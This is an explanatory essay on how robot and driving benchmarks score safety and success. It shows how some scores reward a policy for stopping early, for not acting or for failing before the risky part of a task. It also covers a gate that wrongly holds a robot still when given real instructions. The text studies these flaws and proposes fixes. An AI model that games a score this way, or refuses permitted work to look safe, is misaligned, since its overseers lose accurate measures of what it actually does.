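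Suppose a car's score is the percentage of its route that it completes, multiplied by 0.8 for each infraction. If the car commits one infraction in each tenth of the route, its score after *k* tenths is 10*k* · 0.8^*k*. This is 16.4 after four or five tenths but 10.7 at the end of the route, so the car scores higher if it stops halfway.

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) models the same incentive and finds that stopping early gives the highest score whenever the infraction coefficient is below 0.907. Under the paper's normalised score, stopping early has no advantage, and models that stopped after one kilometre scored much lower. Version 2.1 of the leaderboard changed its penalty to favour completing the whole route. A robot benchmark would have the same flaw if it gave partial credit for a long chore and multiplied that credit by a penalty factor for each broken object.

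### Scores that take account of the work done

A robot that stays still scores 0 on the rate of success without disturbance, as long as the task requires some action. If each policy disturbs at most one object per episode, equally often in successes and failures, policy A has 48 successes without disturbance and policy B has 9. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow instructions, uses this kind of score as its main metric. It warns against reading the rate of safety violations alone, because a policy can keep that rate low by rarely acting, or by failing before it reaches the dangerous part of the task.

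This score still treats as equal some outcomes that an owner might want to distinguish. A policy with 50 successes, all undisturbed, ties with one that has 100 successes and disturbs something in 50 of them. Which policy is preferable depends on *w*. The score also ignores any disturbance in a failed episode.

A separate disturbance rate supplies information that a success rate leaves out. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows why a success rate alone is as misleading as a disturbance count alone. In its simulated obstacle-avoidance task, a collision doesn't end the episode and the robot can reach its goal through a pillar, so success stays near 100% even for a policy that collides in 80% of episodes. The paper therefore reports both the collision rate and the rate of success without a collision. Failures with a collision are rare in this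 task, so the success rate minus the collision rate is close to the rate of success without a collision.

The same subtraction is far off in the RoboPRO benchmark. For π0.5 in clutter, it gives 61% − 32% = 29%, but the measured rate is 48%, because more than half of the episodes with a collision are failures. Evaluators therefore need to record the combinations of task outcome and collision directly.

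Another remedy is to count disturbances only in runs where the robot engages an object that the task concerns. *MANIGUARD* separates these runs from those without engagement. It records all runs without engagement as safe and calls their share of the total the *vacuous-safe share*. Suppose policy B engages a task object in only 20 of its 100 runs and disturbs one object in 10 of those. Its overall safe rate is 90%, but 80 percentage points of that come from runs without engagement, and its safe rate given engagement is 50%. If policy A engages a task object in all 100 of its runs and disturbs one object in each of 40, its safe rate is 60% by either calculation, so it ranks above policy B when runs without engagement are excluded.

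*MANIGUARD* counts no violation before the robot first engages a task object, so its safety results depend on how it defines engagement. A robot that swept a glass off the table on its way to the target, and never reached the target, would count as safe.

*SafeManip* (2026) divides violations by the number of events that could have led to one, so a policy can't lower its violation rate just by avoiding those events. This rate is useful for comparing how carefully robots handle the same kind of situation. It is undefined for a robot that meets no such situations and unreliable for one that meets only a few.

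Ratios like these can also hide how little a policy achieves. In the results of Ni and colleagues, 58% of successes were free of disturbance whether the penalty applied from the start or only in the second stage. But agents penalised from the start succeeded in only 18.0% of episodes, compared with 80.1% for those penalised only in the second stage.

Reporting success and disturbance side by side avoids this. *SafeLife 1.0* graded agents on both reward and side effects in 2019. The two figures don't always produce a ranking, since one policy can do better on success and worse on disturbance. But readers can apply their own *w*, and they can see when one policy does worse than another on both.

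Evaluators can also enter a motionless robot in the benchmark as a reference. If nothing else moves, it should disturb no objects and complete no tasks. If its disturbance count is above 0, something else is moving objects, and that will affect every policy's count. If it succeeds at some tasks, those tasks don't require the robot to act. Any score that ranks the motionless robot first should be reported with a success rate. The agents that began PPO-Lagrangian with a weight of 15 would tie with the motionless robot at 0% on both success and success without disturbance.

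### Competence and collisions in RoboPRO

A policy can have a low count without doing less. In RoboPRO's cluttered scenes, π0.5 had the highest success rate of the three policies and the lowest collision rate, so ranking them by collision rate alone would have put the most capable policy first. Li and colleagues conclude that competence and collision avoidance do not conflict.

Three policies are a small sample, and their other results are less consistent. In clutter, X-VLA succeeds less often than π0 but also collides less often. In clean scenes, X-VLA has the lowest success rate of the three and the fewest collisions. When the experimenters reworded the instructions on a subset of 12 tasks, X-VLA again collided less often than π0.5 (27% of episodes compared with 29%), although it also succeeded far less often (33% compared with 58%).

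The failed episodes help explain why more competent policies can have fewer collisions. In tasks that chain several skills, most of π0.5's episodes with a collision were failures. A robot can fail by doing very little, which lowers the collision count, or by missing its grasp and pushing through the surrounding objects, which raises it. A more capable policy fails in this second way less often, which can more than offset the extra collisions that come from attempting more.

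Li and colleagues infer that the additional collisions in longer tasks come from failed episodes, not from chaining skills itself. Their published averages imply success rates of about 71% for single-skill tasks and 50% for chained ones, and these rates can be used to estimate how often each kind of episode includes a collision.

| Task | Collision rate in successes | Collision rate in failures |
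|---|---|---|
| Single skill | About 13% | About 35% |
| Several skills | About 18% | About 46% |

In both kinds of task, failed episodes include a collision more than twice as often as successful ones, which supports the emphasis on failure. But the collision rate also rises with task length among successful episodes, so longer tasks seem to add some risk even when the robot completes them. It is also uncertain whether collisions cause failures or failures lead to collisions. A collision can make the robot fail, for instance by knocking the target out of reach, but a failed episode may also last longer and leave more time for collisions.

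*SafeManip* provides evidence on the other side, because the most capable policies could sometimes be the least safe per opportunity on complex tasks. Their greater activity can't explain this, since the measure divides by the number of risky situations. The two benchmarks use different tasks and definitions of a violation, so neither refutes the other. Together they give no reason to assume that a successful policy is careful or that a careful-looking one is idle without checking both success and violation rates.

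### When the robot should hold still

Some instructions call for no action, and a robot given one should stay still. A VLA policy that has learned only from demonstrations has no penalty pushing it towards inaction. Jang and colleagues gave six such policies an empty instruction, and all six moved in every episode. A policy is at risk of freezing mainly when developers add a penalty or a mechanism that holds the robot back.

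The experiment also shows that an object count is a poor measure of whether a robot has started. With the instruction "do something", a policy called SmolVLA completed no task in 200 episodes, and in 153 of them its gripper touched nothing. Its arm still moved at least 5 cm in each of those 153, with a median maximum displacement of 42 cm. If the rest of the arm touched nothing either, the object count would be 0, the same as for a robot that had stayed in place. Jang and colleagues therefore treat completing no task, touching nothing and not starting as different properties, and argue that a safety case requires not starting.

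One tested mechanism is a gate that compares the policy's first planned motion with the motion it would plan for an empty instruction. If the two are nearly the same, the gate holds the arm still for the whole episode. For five of the six policies, the gate held the arm still in at least 96% of episodes with an empty, vague or nonsensical instruction, and wrongly blocked no more than 5% of real instructions.

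With π0.5, the gate let the robot act in 34% of episodes with a nonsensical instruction and blocked it in 22% of episodes with a real one, which reduced success on real instructions from 96.0% to 73.5%. The count of moved and broken objects on real instructions would probably fall too, because a blocked robot disturbs nothing, so the gate would appear to have made the robot more careful. To detect this mistake, an evaluator needs separate scores for episodes that require action and episodes that require stillness, because a robot that never moves would score 0% on the first set and 100% on the second.
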